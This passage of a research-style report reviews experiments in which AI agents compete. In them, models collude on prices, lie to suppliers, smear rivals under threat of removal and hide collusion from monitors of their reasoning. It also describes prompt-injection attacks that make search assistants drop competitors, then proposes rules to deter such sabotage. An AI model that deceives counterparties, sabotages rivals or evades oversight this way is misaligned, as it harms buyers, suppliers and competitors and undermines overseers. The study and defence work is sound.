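TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, by Andon Labs' count, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs in the July round, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. Opus 5 may have had more agreements to break, since Andon Labs found that it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

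Breaking a price truce is dishonest, but like other price cuts, it usually isn't sabotage. Customers are better off than they were under the truce.

It is different if an agent proposes a truce it never means to keep. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in July and soon sold below it. Suppose two machines are selling a drink for $2.00, and one agent proposes a minimum of $2.50, intending to charge $2.40. If the other agent believes it and matches the $2.50 minimum, the first can charge 40 cents more than before and still be the cheaper machine. The proposal then works like a false order on an exchange, because it leads a rival to choose a bad price. It would bring no benefit if the rival ignored it and stayed at $2.00. An agent may also propose a minimum price sincerely and change its mind when sales fall, which would produce the same sequence of prices. Only evidence of what the agent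 planned when it made the proposal, such as its written reasoning, could distinguish the two cases.

Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that none of these three newer models colluded in its September tests. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had joined cartels in every game two months earlier. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, so a model could do well there without fixing prices. But Andon Labs also found that Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers, and a lie to a rival could lead that rival to choose a worse price or supplier.

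Four games are too few to show how often these models would collude, especially since the three agents in each game affected one another. For example, an agent willing to fix prices may never be invited to if its competitors refuse to collude. Opus 5.5's repeated refusals are stronger evidence than the absence of a cartel, because the model considered colluding and turned it down.

### Lying to suppliers

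The September models still deceived their suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda, a price its current supplier had refused, when it was actually paying $1.35. The competing supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for a soft drink when the real price was $2.55. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

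These lies harm the supplier, but they do not lower a rival's performance. The agent gains because it pays less for its stock, and it would gain just as much if every competing machine did equally well. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 told these lies in solo runs, where there was no competing machine. Cheaper stock may later help an agent undercut a rival, but it would then win by charging less, even though it got the stock dishonestly.

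Lying to a supplier would be sabotage if it made the supplier treat a competitor worse. For example, an agent might claim that a rival doesn't pay its bills, so that the supplier demands cash in advance or refuses to deliver. Salop and Scheffman discuss a similar, well-known American case, in which the retailer Broadway-Hale allegedly induced suppliers not to sell to a competitor called Klor's. If those were the most efficient suppliers, the boycott would have raised Klor's costs even though Klor's could still buy elsewhere.

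Asking for a low price is different, because a buyer that says it will pay no more than $1.00, or leaves when the supplier refuses, has not lied or harmed a competitor. Much of an agent's success in this simulation comes from this kind of hard bargaining, so counting every aggressive email as misconduct would make the best negotiators look the most dangerous.

### Does it matter that the models know it is a simulation?

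A critic could say that the Arena shows only how models play a game, and that fixing prices there might be no different from bluffing in poker. The customers and suppliers aren't real, nobody loses money, and the instructions make the final bank balance the only measure of success.

The models' reasoning partly supports this. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices and that the rules did not seem to forbid it. Andon Labs acknowledges that models can excuse bad behaviour this way when they think no real people are affected.

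In its report on Opus 4.6, quoted by Claude World, Andon Labs conceded that it was not particularly concerned about the behaviour itself, given that it happened in a simulation. Its concern was about training. AI companies once trained models mainly as helpful assistants, but they increasingly use reinforcement learning to train them to achieve goals. A model that learns to pursue a goal by any available means might do the same outside a simulation.

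This reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction about real businesses that the Arena cannot confirm. There is stronger evidence against a narrower form of the objection, that the simulation and the profit target are enough to explain what the models did. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price-fixing invitation in its games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, though it was playing for the same kind of score. Opus 5.5 repeatedly refused to collude. The set-up therefore allows misconduct but doesn't force it, and part of the difference in behavior must come from the models themselves.

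Fable 5's reasoning also suggests that it did not see the whole exercise as a harmless game. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which it would have had no reason to do if it believed nothing in the simulation mattered. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided conduct that was easy to detect but allowed itself some that was harder to detect. Alternatively, training may have taught it firmer rules about fraud than about pricing.

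Knowing about the simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude after considering what punishment the simulation might contain, and Andon Labs concluded that it was avoiding bad consequences more than acting on principle. Earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. If a model refuses because it suspects a test, its refusals are as weak evidence about real markets as another model's cartels are. The same caution applies to Opus 5.5's thirty refusals, which are encouraging but don't prove that the model would refuse in a real business.

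The instruction to maximise profit is a weaker excuse than the simulation, because a real owner might well give an agent the same goal. Most owners would also expect the agent to obey the law, but they may not think to say so. An Arena run whose only change was an added instruction to act lawfully would show how much that omission affects the agents' behaviour. Telling some agents that their customers were real would test how much the simulation affects it, if the agents believed the claim.

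Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest that avoids the problem of belief by having AI systems invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. At an early stage, ten of the fifteen businesses listed had made no sales, and all of them had lost money. They sold different things, from funeral programmes to translations, so most had few customers in common and little to gain from raising one another's costs.

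## Damaging a rival in the eyes of buyers and judges

In many competitions a third party picks the winner, such as a shopper choosing a camera, a reviewer scoring a paper, or an AI agent deciding which of several weather services to call. A competitor can win by making that third party think less of a rival's product, without changing the product itself.

Suppose a buyer rates three sellers 7, 8 and 8 out of 10 and buys from the best. The seller rated 7 could outperform its rivals by improving its product until it deserves a 9. It could also lie about its product so that the buyer rates it 9, which is dishonest but isn't sabotage, because the buyer's opinion of the rivals hasn't changed. Or it could spread lies about both rivals until the buyer rates them 6. This is sabotage, because the seller gains only if the rivals' ratings fall. True criticism also works by lowering a rival's rating,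 but a good rival can still win on the quality of its product.

Konrad's reasoning about bystanders implies that boasting should be more common than smearing in markets with many sellers, because a false boast gives a seller an advantage over every rival, whereas a smear removes only its target.

### Reviewers who are also competitors

Li and colleagues simulated conferences in which competitors write papers and review one another's. The version with language models had fifty agents and ran for ten rounds. Each paper had four reviewers, and the conference accepted the 27% of papers with the highest average scores. A reviewer could report its honest score or, for a rival's paper, a score two steps lower on the scale. This turned an 8 into a 5, which lowered the paper's average by 0.75. The organisers audited dishonest reviews with a probability of 1% and suspended anyone they caught for two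 rounds.

A lone saboteur gains little, because the place it frees will probably go to another agent's paper. If 40 rejected papers are equally likely to take that place and one of them is the saboteur's, the saboteur has a 2.5% chance of getting it. A ring of five agents with one paper each among the 40 has a 12.5% chance, at the same risk of an audit.

Ten of the fifty agents belonged to two such rings. The table shows how often reviewers marked down a rival's paper when they could. Authors could submit either a fixed number of papers per round or a number that rose with their past scores.

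| Model | Submission limit | Ring members' goal | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Fixed | Acceptances for the whole ring | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek | Tied to past scores | Acceptances for the whole ring | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | Fixed | Own acceptances only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen | Fixed | Acceptances for the whole ring | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen | Tied to past scores | Acceptances for the whole ring | 32% | 11% |
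| Qwen | Fixed | Own acceptances only | 26% | 15% |

Reviewers outside the rings sabotaged about as often as reviewers in conferences that had no rings, so only ring members sabotaged more. Removing the shared goal cut the gap between members and others from 63 percentage points to 28 for DeepSeek, but only from 17 to 12 for Qwen.

Li and colleagues link the remaining gap to in-group bias, a tendency to favour one's own group that earlier studies had found in language models. Loyalty to the ring is a reasonable explanation, but there are at least two others. First, members might have helped their allies in the hope of later favours, since members almost always gave allies' papers the top score and the instructions said the game would probably continue after each round. Second, the instructions may have made cheating seem normal in that setting, because they described the ring as an informal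 alliance and let members inflate allies' scores. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents a shared group name but no way to help one another.

When the submission limit depends on past scores, a low review does more damage because it also reduces how many papers the rival may submit later. In a larger simulation with 500 simple numerical agents, this rule raised the rate of sabotage from 10% to 61%. DeepSeek reviewers outside the rings also sabotaged more under the rule, though Qwen reviewers did not. In the larger simulation, sabotage mainly made scores less informative, reducing their correlation with the papers' true quality by 0.20. When only authors with accepted papers could review, sabotage also gave an advantage to those who started out eligible. They averaged 0.316 acceptances per round, compared with 0.287 for the others, while honest conferences had almost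 no gap.

In the DeepSeek conferences without rings, however, the total value of accepted papers was higher with sabotage than without it, by 8% under the fixed limit and 15% under the other. The conference may have had more papers to accept, since authors chose to submit nothing about half as often when sabotage was possible. So the increase probably doesn't mean that sabotage improved the selection.

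### Debating under threat of removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* studied competitors who had to impress a separate evaluator. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same task over several rounds and read one another's proposals. The instructions said that only one proposal would win, and that the losing agent would get nothing and be removed from the platform. The ordinary debates used for comparison included no such threat.

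Another language model then scored every contribution from 0 to 4 on several kinds of behaviour. Two of these behaviours match the distinction between boasting and smearing. "Puffery" meant making grand, uncheckable claims about one's own proposal, and "aggressiveness" meant belittling opponents or their ideas. In some debates, a fair judge commented after each round, using only criteria related to the task.

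| Task | Behaviour | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | Self-praise | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Persuasive essays | Attacks on peers | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Research proposals | Self-praise | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Research proposals | Attacks on peers | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Factual questions | Self-praise | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Factual questions | Attacks on peers | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

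The threat increased both behaviours in all three tasks, and self-praise remained the more common. Both were much rarer on factual questions, perhaps because boasting has little effect when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

Not all of these attacks were sabotage. The scoring counted an agent as aggressive if it presented an opponent's idea as incomplete or inferior, but such criticism is a normal part of debate and helps an evaluator if it is true. Other attacks had less substance. One agent called its opponents' plans for protecting privacy "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric".

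The quality of the work declined under the threat. The share of correct answers to factual questions dropped slightly, from 24% to 20%. In the essays, the average accuracy of factual claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.50 to 0.26. With a fair judge, the essays' accuracy rose to 0.36, but the share of correct answers to factual questions fell further, to 10%. The researchers suggest that the judge's comments made the debaters agree too soon and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.

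In the research proposals, the fair judge almost eliminated attacks on peers but reduced self-praise by only a third. A judge who comments on each proposal separately gives debaters little reason to discuss anyone else's, but they can still hope to make their own sound better. With a biased judge, who praised one favoured debater whatever it wrote, attacks also became less common, but several models began to flatter the judge.

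The researchers also let the debaters judge one another by voting each round on the worst proposal, whose author then had to leave. The debates were more polite than under the threat alone, but the votes became more strategic. Between the first and third rounds of voting, the score for condemning an opponent to save oneself rose from 0.08 to 0.42 in the essay debates and from 0.04 to 0.48 in the research debates. By the third round few debaters were left, so each removal brought the others much closer to winning.

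Scores for attacks on peers were lower in all three tasks with ten debaters than with four, as one would expect from Konrad's argument. But the larger group included six other models, which could also explain the difference.

### Making a search tool drop a competitor

Many shoppers now ask a language model to search the web and recommend products. The model reads pages written by sellers, who can include text meant to influence it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested this on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search service Perplexity, using web pages for invented products. Their most effective method for search was prompt injection, which this report has already described in negotiations, but here it targeted the buyer's assistant.

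In one test, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras before the attack. After an injection was added to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera about two and a half times as often as the other. The attacker's camera could not rise above its original 100%, so the whole effect came from the competitor's fall, which makes this a clear case of sabotage. Another test mixed self-promotion with harm to others. An invented camera competed with models from real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, and the attack raised Bing's recommendation rate for it from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

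An attacker can even put the injection on a page that seems unconnected with its product. The researchers added one to a site to make Bing cite one invented newspaper and ignore all others. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks in a similar contest. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page with the injection, so a competitor would have trouble finding out who was responsible. Ordinary search optimisation offers few ways to push a rival down directly.

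With four competing listings, a seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did. But when several sellers attacked, the search tools recommended all of them less often than when nobody did, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the apple-gathering game. Buyers lose as well, because they get a worse answer or none.

Competitors can be harmed even when nobody attacks them. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) studied skincare brands that adapted their marketing to three commercial language models. When every brand used the same strategy, a brand's payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the paper's measure, but brands that stayed out got no recommendations. Marketing in the language of authority, including made-up clinical evidence, helped a product as much as an extra 0.17 stars in its rating. A brand may therefore feel forced to exaggerate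 even if it would prefer that nobody did.

The experiments on search tools are more than two years old, and Microsoft said at the time that it was adding protections. The experiments also made the attacker's task easier, because most requests told the tool to look on the researchers' website. A real attacker would first have to get its page into the search results.

### False alarms in a simulated marketplace

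*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. Some promoted the business itself, with fake awards, invented reviews or an instruction to choose it. Others attacked competitors, with a food-safety scare about nearby restaurants or a prompt injection claiming that the authorities had closed a named rival.

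Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the injection about competitors had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. Bansal and colleagues report that fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models, so a dishonest business could have won those customers without mentioning a competitor.

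The main measure was how much money the manipulative business received, so it cannot show whether a scare worked by frightening customers away from one rival. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Still, the results suggest that resistance to manipulation depends on the customer's model, which a seller can't control and may not know.

The experiment also revealed a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. Agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This bias rewards sellers for answering quickly, which is a fair way to compete even if speed matters more here than it should. It would also reward a business that sabotaged a competitor by slowing down its replies, for example by flooding it with fake enquiries, though nobody tried this in the experiment.

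### Tools that want an agent's business

An agent often has to choose between other programs too, such as rival services for sending email or converting addresses into map coordinates. It usually knows little more about each tool than the name and description its provider wrote. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite a tool's name and description repeatedly, keeping the version that agents chose most often. Each tool competed with four others that could do the same job, so an even split would have given each about 20% of selections. Rewriting raised a tool's average share to 82% with DeepSeek's model and to 34% with Llama 3.1.

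This took little skill, since adding the same few boastful sentences to every description, including a false claim of endorsement by OpenAI, worked even better on five of the six models tested. The agent used only one tool per request, so a tool could gain requests only by taking them from other tools. Taking requests from rivals is not in itself sabotage, because the agent could still read the rivals' own descriptions unchanged. However, the rewriting model was told to hint at comparisons with competitors, so some of its descriptions may have come closer to disparaging them.

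Newer models still respond to praise. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of tools. Adding praise that made no factual claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the praised tool's description gave a limit too low for the request, nano still chose it 51% of the time, compared with 16% without praise. For a task involving a 300-megabyte file, nano chose a tool limited to 5 megabytes in 80% of trials.

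Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, so they did not ignore the facts altogether. They made most of their mistakes when comparing numbers, often in different units. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes. In an earlier, less controlled experiment, Wang found that sales language affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than it affected four other models, and no single kind of praise had much effect on it.

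Sellers' agents may start making false claims without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents based on five models rewrote the descriptions of their own tools over many rounds, while other agents chose between the tools using only those descriptions. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty, but the sellers began to advertise information that their tools did not provide, and copied the wording of the competitors that buyers chose most often. The name refers to monetary inflation, because each claim is worth less as more sellers make it. An honest seller then loses business even though its competitors have said nothing about it.

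### When training rewards the better sales pitch

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the clearest example of deceptive self-promotion. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and twenty simulated customers said which they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

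The trained models generally won more customers but also made more false claims, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. For example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. One trained model praised its "high-quality materials", and another called it silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

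El and Zou report that misrepresentation rose by 14% in that model, but the absolute increase was small. The rate went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 in a test of 1,024 products. Misrepresentation also rose on average when they repeated the training with a different simulated audience. False statements in election messages had risen with the first audience, but the average change with the second was zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for a modest increase in misleading sales pitches than for a general loss of honesty.

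None of the false product claims in their examples lowered the buyer's opinion of a competitor. The training method may explain this. Both pitches in each comparison were for the same product, so disparaging another company's watch case would not have helped one pitch beat the other in any obvious way.

The election statements came closer to an attack. After training, one candidate's statement changed from a general promise to defend the US Constitution to opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The target was a political movement, not the opposing candidate, since here too the model was competing against another statement written for the same candidate. To find out whether rewarding sales or votes teaches models to smear a rival, researchers would need to train competing models to pitch different products or candidates and let each model see what its opponent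 was offering.

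## Designing competitions and markets that discourage sabotage

El and Zou's training gave a model little to gain by disparaging another company's products. An organiser can deliberately create the same situation by setting rules that make harming a rival unprofitable, difficult or risky.

### Paying for output as well as rank

In Lazear's tournament model, a smaller prize gap reduces sabotage but also reduces effort by the same proportion. The organiser can restore the lost effort by also paying contestants for each unit they produce. Effort then raises both a contestant's pay and its chance of winning, while sabotage still raises only its chance of winning. The table uses the same costs as the starting case of the earlier example.

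| Prize gap | Pay per unit of own output | Effort | Sabotage | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

This remedy requires a reliable measure of each contestant's output. Ranking, unlike absolute scoring, cancels out shared luck. If a programming contest sets unusually hard problems, every absolute score falls but the ranking need not change. Some competitions also have a single indivisible prize, such as a contract. Agents that draw on the same scarce supply can gain from removing a rival even under absolute scoring, as the apple-gathering players did.

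The evidence that language models respond to such changes is mixed. The threat of removal in *The Hunger Game Debate* made models more hostile, but the instructions also called the debate a "zero-sum game", and this wording may have mattered as much as the stakes. A fair judge helped keep the debaters on topic. In the essay task, debaters under threat drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases without the judge and in 9.1% with it.

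The conference simulation by Li and colleagues suggests that language models react less to payoffs than simple numerical agents do. Tying submission limits to past scores made the numerical agents sabotage far more, and the loss in the total value of accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 13.5%. The language models' rates of sabotage changed much less. A fixed limit is still the safer rule, but it will probably change language models' behaviour less than the theory predicts.

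Organisers can also reward agents for helping one another. Yadav and colleagues tested a bonus for sharing information, which raised the output of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 50% to 80%. Some models then began sending information that nobody had requested, which did no damage only because the system cancelled duplicates. The researchers studied withheld help rather than sabotage. In a real contest, a rival could earn such a bonus by giving useless help.

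### Limiting what one hostile judge can do

When competitors judge one another, random assignment makes it hard to target a particular rival. If each paper has four reviewers drawn from 99 other people, each of those people has a 4% chance of reviewing it. With 9,999 others, the chance is 0.04%. Random assignment does not stop a reviewer who is willing to mark down any competitor.

Letting reviewers ask for particular papers removes this protection. Li and colleagues simulated collusion in a pool of 10,000 reviewers. A ring of 20 reviewers got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion when assignment was random, and 71.0% when the organisers granted 30% of members' requests to review allies' papers. A saboteur could use such requests to be assigned a chosen rival's paper.

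Another option is to ignore each paper's highest and lowest scores. If four reviewers would honestly give a paper 8 and one of them reports 5, the average falls to 7.25, but the average of the middle two scores remains 8. Two saboteurs among the four would still lower the average of the middle two. The rule also discards the score of a lone reviewer who has found a real error. In Li and colleagues' tests, again of collusion, the rule removed only 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50 reviewers.

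### Separate accounts, quotas and a list of who is at work

An organiser can also take away the means of attack by giving each agent its own account, files and share of computing power, without administrator rights. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the agents fought over the one machine where they all had administrator rights. On such a machine, agents could instead submit changes for a separate program or a person to install. This causes delay, since every change has to wait for that program or person.

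Anthropic used a somewhat similar arrangement when it asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, all of them shared a forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new. Anthropic reports that the agents specialised and built tools, and does not mention any fights between them. But these agents had a common task and no prize, so the result is only weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

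Quotas protect agents from rivals that flood a shared server with requests. Suppose a server can answer 90 requests a second and chooses which to answer at random. Two agents send 30 requests a second each, and a third sends 840. The first two get an average of 3 answers a second each, whereas a quota of 30 per agent would let the server answer all their requests. Strict quotas waste capacity when some agents are idle, but the server can lend out the unused share. An agent that can open ten accounts will also get ten quotas, so quotas depend on knowing who owns each account.

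Telling agents who else is at work takes little effort but is untested. It could ease mistaken suspicion, but it could also show an attacker its target. A sensible notice would therefore list the other agents' tasks and a person to contact about conflicts, but leave out account names and other details useful in an attack. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents can agree on procedures, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's inclination to collaborate.

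### Trading in batches

Permissions cannot stop spoofing, because any trader's account must be able to place and cancel orders. Exchanges can instead change how they execute orders. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The aim was to end the costly race to be the fastest trader, but the design also affects sabotage.

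During each interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders without anyone else seeing them. The exchange then adds up all the orders and sets one price at which supply meets demand. Suppose buyers want 20 units and will pay up to 103. One seller offers 14 units at 100 or more, and two others offer 8 and 4 units at 102 or more. The price is 102, because below that only 14 units are for sale. All 20 units trade at 102, including those from the seller who would have accepted 100.

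The other two sellers have 12 units between them, but buyers need only 6 more. If both sellers' orders arrived in the same interval, each sells half, regardless of which order came first. An order left over from an earlier interval would have priority. The exchange then publishes the price, the quantity traded, and the total supply and demand at each price. Unfilled orders carry over to the next auction.

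Processing orders in batches makes it less useful to slow a rival down. In continuous trading, a one-millisecond delay can make the rival lose a race. If orders are collected over 100 milliseconds and processed together, the same delay makes the rival miss the auction only if its order would have arrived in the last millisecond.

Batching also makes spoofing riskier. A false order withdrawn before the auction misleads nobody because other traders never see it. To appear in the published totals, it must stay in for at least one auction, where someone may trade with it. A spoofer could still bid a little below the market, let other traders see the bid in the totals, and withdraw it before the next auction.

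In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) simulated both kinds of market. Their spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid. The table shows results for 200 traders and a security whose value changed a lot. Surplus again measures traders' gains, and efficiency is the share of all possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

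| Measure | Continuous trading | Batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofer's surplus | 6,664 | −20,796 |
| Other traders' average surplus without spoofing | 6,420 | 6,417 |
| Other traders' average surplus with spoofing | 6,049 | 6,739 |
| False units that traded | About 3 | About 1,457 |
| Efficiency without spoofing | 68% | 77% |
| Efficiency with spoofing | 50% | 60% |

The spoofer lost heavily in the batch auctions because it received no new prices between auctions and could not tell when to move its false bids. When the traders could choose their strategies, they spoofed 29% of the time in the continuous market and never in the batch auctions. Ending each auction at a random moment increased the spoofer's losses slightly. But spoofing reduced efficiency by about the same amount in both markets, so batching protected the other traders' profits better than it protected the market as a whole.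 The spoofer's strategy was designed for continuous trading, and one designed for auctions might lose much less.

Batching has drawbacks for honest traders too. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that even traders in a hurry have to wait for the auction, and nobody knows beforehand whether their order will trade. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges had not adopted the proposal. In Europe, several venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A spoofer can therefore avoid the auctions by staying in the continuous market.

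The American exchange IEX responded differently to the speed race and delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. The delay would have done little against Michael Coscia's decoys, since one round of his scheme took about two-thirds of a second.

### Charging for cancellations or forbidding quick ones

A fee on each cancelled order would make false orders cost money, and a fee of more than about $3 would have removed Coscia's profit. But honest traders cancel constantly too. At Nasdaq's cancellation rate of 95%, traders cancel 19 orders for every one that remains, so a $3 fee would add $57 to the cost of each completed order. A fee that rose with the size of the order would fall more heavily on decoys, but also on honest traders who place large orders.

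*A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) summarises a debate over using fees to deter manipulation. Some researchers recommend fees, while others warn that they would discourage the traders who keep offers available to everyone else, and could slow a market's recovery after a crash.

Under a minimum resting time, traders could not cancel an order for, say, half a second after placing it. Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this would hurt spoofers. In their continuous market, spoofers that reacted slowly to price changes could lose large sums because other traders filled their false orders. However, they slowed only the spoofer, while a resting time would slow everyone. A market maker offering 10 units at 101 when news raises their value to 103 could not withdraw the offer, and would lose 20. It would probably protect itself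 by charging more in normal times. The rule might even make false orders more convincing, since other traders would know that no order could vanish immediately.

### Hiding the best prices

Wang and colleagues propose that the exchange hide part of the order book from all traders. With one level hidden, the public book begins at the second-best bid and ask. Traders can't see false bids placed at the hidden prices, so a spoofer has to place them further from the market, where they have less influence.

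The researchers simulated markets with 64 ordinary traders and one spoofer, which bought early, could place false bids for 200 units, and then sold. Hiding price levels greatly reduced both the false rise in price and the spoofer's profit. When the security's value changed little or moderately, ordinary traders did better with one or two levels hidden than in a market with a spoofer and no levels hidden.

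Hiding price levels also deprives honest traders of the most informative prices. When the exchange hid four levels, far fewer traders found it worthwhile to learn from the order book. In the market where the value changed most, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because prices were often out of date by the time they became visible. Investors would also have to send orders without knowing the best available price.

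A spoofer can try to find the hidden bids by placing small orders at gradually higher prices. In the moderately changing market with one level hidden, this was profitable only if the spoofer allowed itself five to nine attempts each time when raising the price one step per attempt, or three to five when raising it two steps. Placing and cancelling so many orders would make the spoofer easier to detect, and some of the orders would trade by accident. More aggressive searches were unprofitable because other traders accepted the orders left at hidden prices.

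### Warnings, fines and suspensions

Penalties can deter sabotage that an organiser cannot block. If an agent gains 100 from sabotage and has a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of more than 1,000 makes sabotage unprofitable. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to exceed 10,000.

The best recent experiment with language models concerns collusion, not sabotage. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models run firms that each decided how much of two goods to produce. Without intervention, the firms often divided the market, with each dominating one good. The researchers compared this baseline with two remedies: a written ban in the instructions and a program that enforced penalties. The program monitored public market data and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. Firms could earn back good standing.

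Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of runs without any rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with penalties. GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban, with its average score on a collusion scale from 0 to 4 rising from 2.93 to 3.60. The threat of penalties alone was not enough, since the program had to warn, fine or suspend a firm in 81 of 90 runs.

This result needs some caution even for collusion, because the program penalised firms for concentrated markets and specialised production, and the researchers measured success by the same two quantities. The firms may partly have learned to stay below the thresholds. Such a program would also detect sabotage poorly, because an agent with a better product and an agent that has sabotaged its rival can both end up with most of the market. To detect sabotage, an organiser needs records of what each agent did, such as the commands it ran.

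Penalties do not always deter language models. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing what to post. They picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after a post was removed, and 34.5% after a round with no removals. The comparison is a misleading measure of deterrence, because the agents most inclined to post harmful content also had more posts removed. But nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices, which suggests that they were not responding closely to their own payoffs, as an agent must for a fine to deter it.

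Pressure can also make oversight less effective. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that oversight could reduce price-fixing among language-model sellers, but that sellers under urgent pressure could keep coordinating despite it. An agent facing elimination might likewise risk a penalty to sabotage a rival, though the study did not test this.

An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its intentions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that researchers could steer pricing agents towards extreme collusion without another language model noticing anything in their reasoning. The paper therefore recommends certifying agents by their behaviour in realistic tests. A similar test for sabotage would have to give agents a real opportunity to harm a rival, and a model that recognised the test might behave better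 than usual.

### Identity, reputation and deposits

Organisers also have to penalise the right agent. In the migration experiment, one agent planned to have its program identify itself as another agent's. An organiser that relied on how programs identify themselves could punish the impersonated agent.

Digital signatures are a partial solution. Each agent signs its actions with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A false label would fail the check. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe proposals to combine permanent identities of this kind with activity records that nobody can alter.

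A signature shows which key an agent used, but not who was behind the action. An agent with administrator rights could copy a rival's key and sign as that rival. Prompt injection makes it harder to identify the attacker, because the victim carries out the harmful action and signs it with its own key. The organiser would then need to know what the victim had read as well as what it did.

Reputation can discourage sabotage if buyers and organisers can look up an agent's past conduct. But if the record is tied to a single agent, the owner can avoid it by replacing that agent with a fresh copy. Tying the record to the owner gives the owner a reason to supervise every agent, although a person with several companies may still avoid it. Markets can also treat unknown agents with suspicion, but this disadvantages honest newcomers.

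A deposit works even against an agent that plans to leave, because the organiser already holds the money. But if sabotage gains an agent 100 and has a 1% chance of detection, each agent would need to deposit more than 10,000, which would keep small competitors out. Agents may accept losing a smaller deposit as a business expense. Ethereum's slashing penalty did not stop the Peraire-Bueno brothers. None of the language-model experiments described here tested whether deposits or reputations reduce sabotage.

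### When the complaint is the attack

A reporting system can expose sabotage that the organiser would otherwise miss, but a false report can get an honest rival suspended. If reporting takes little effort and carries no penalty, and suspensions are immediate, a false report may be the easiest form of attack. An agent can also plant evidence before reporting by imitating its rival.

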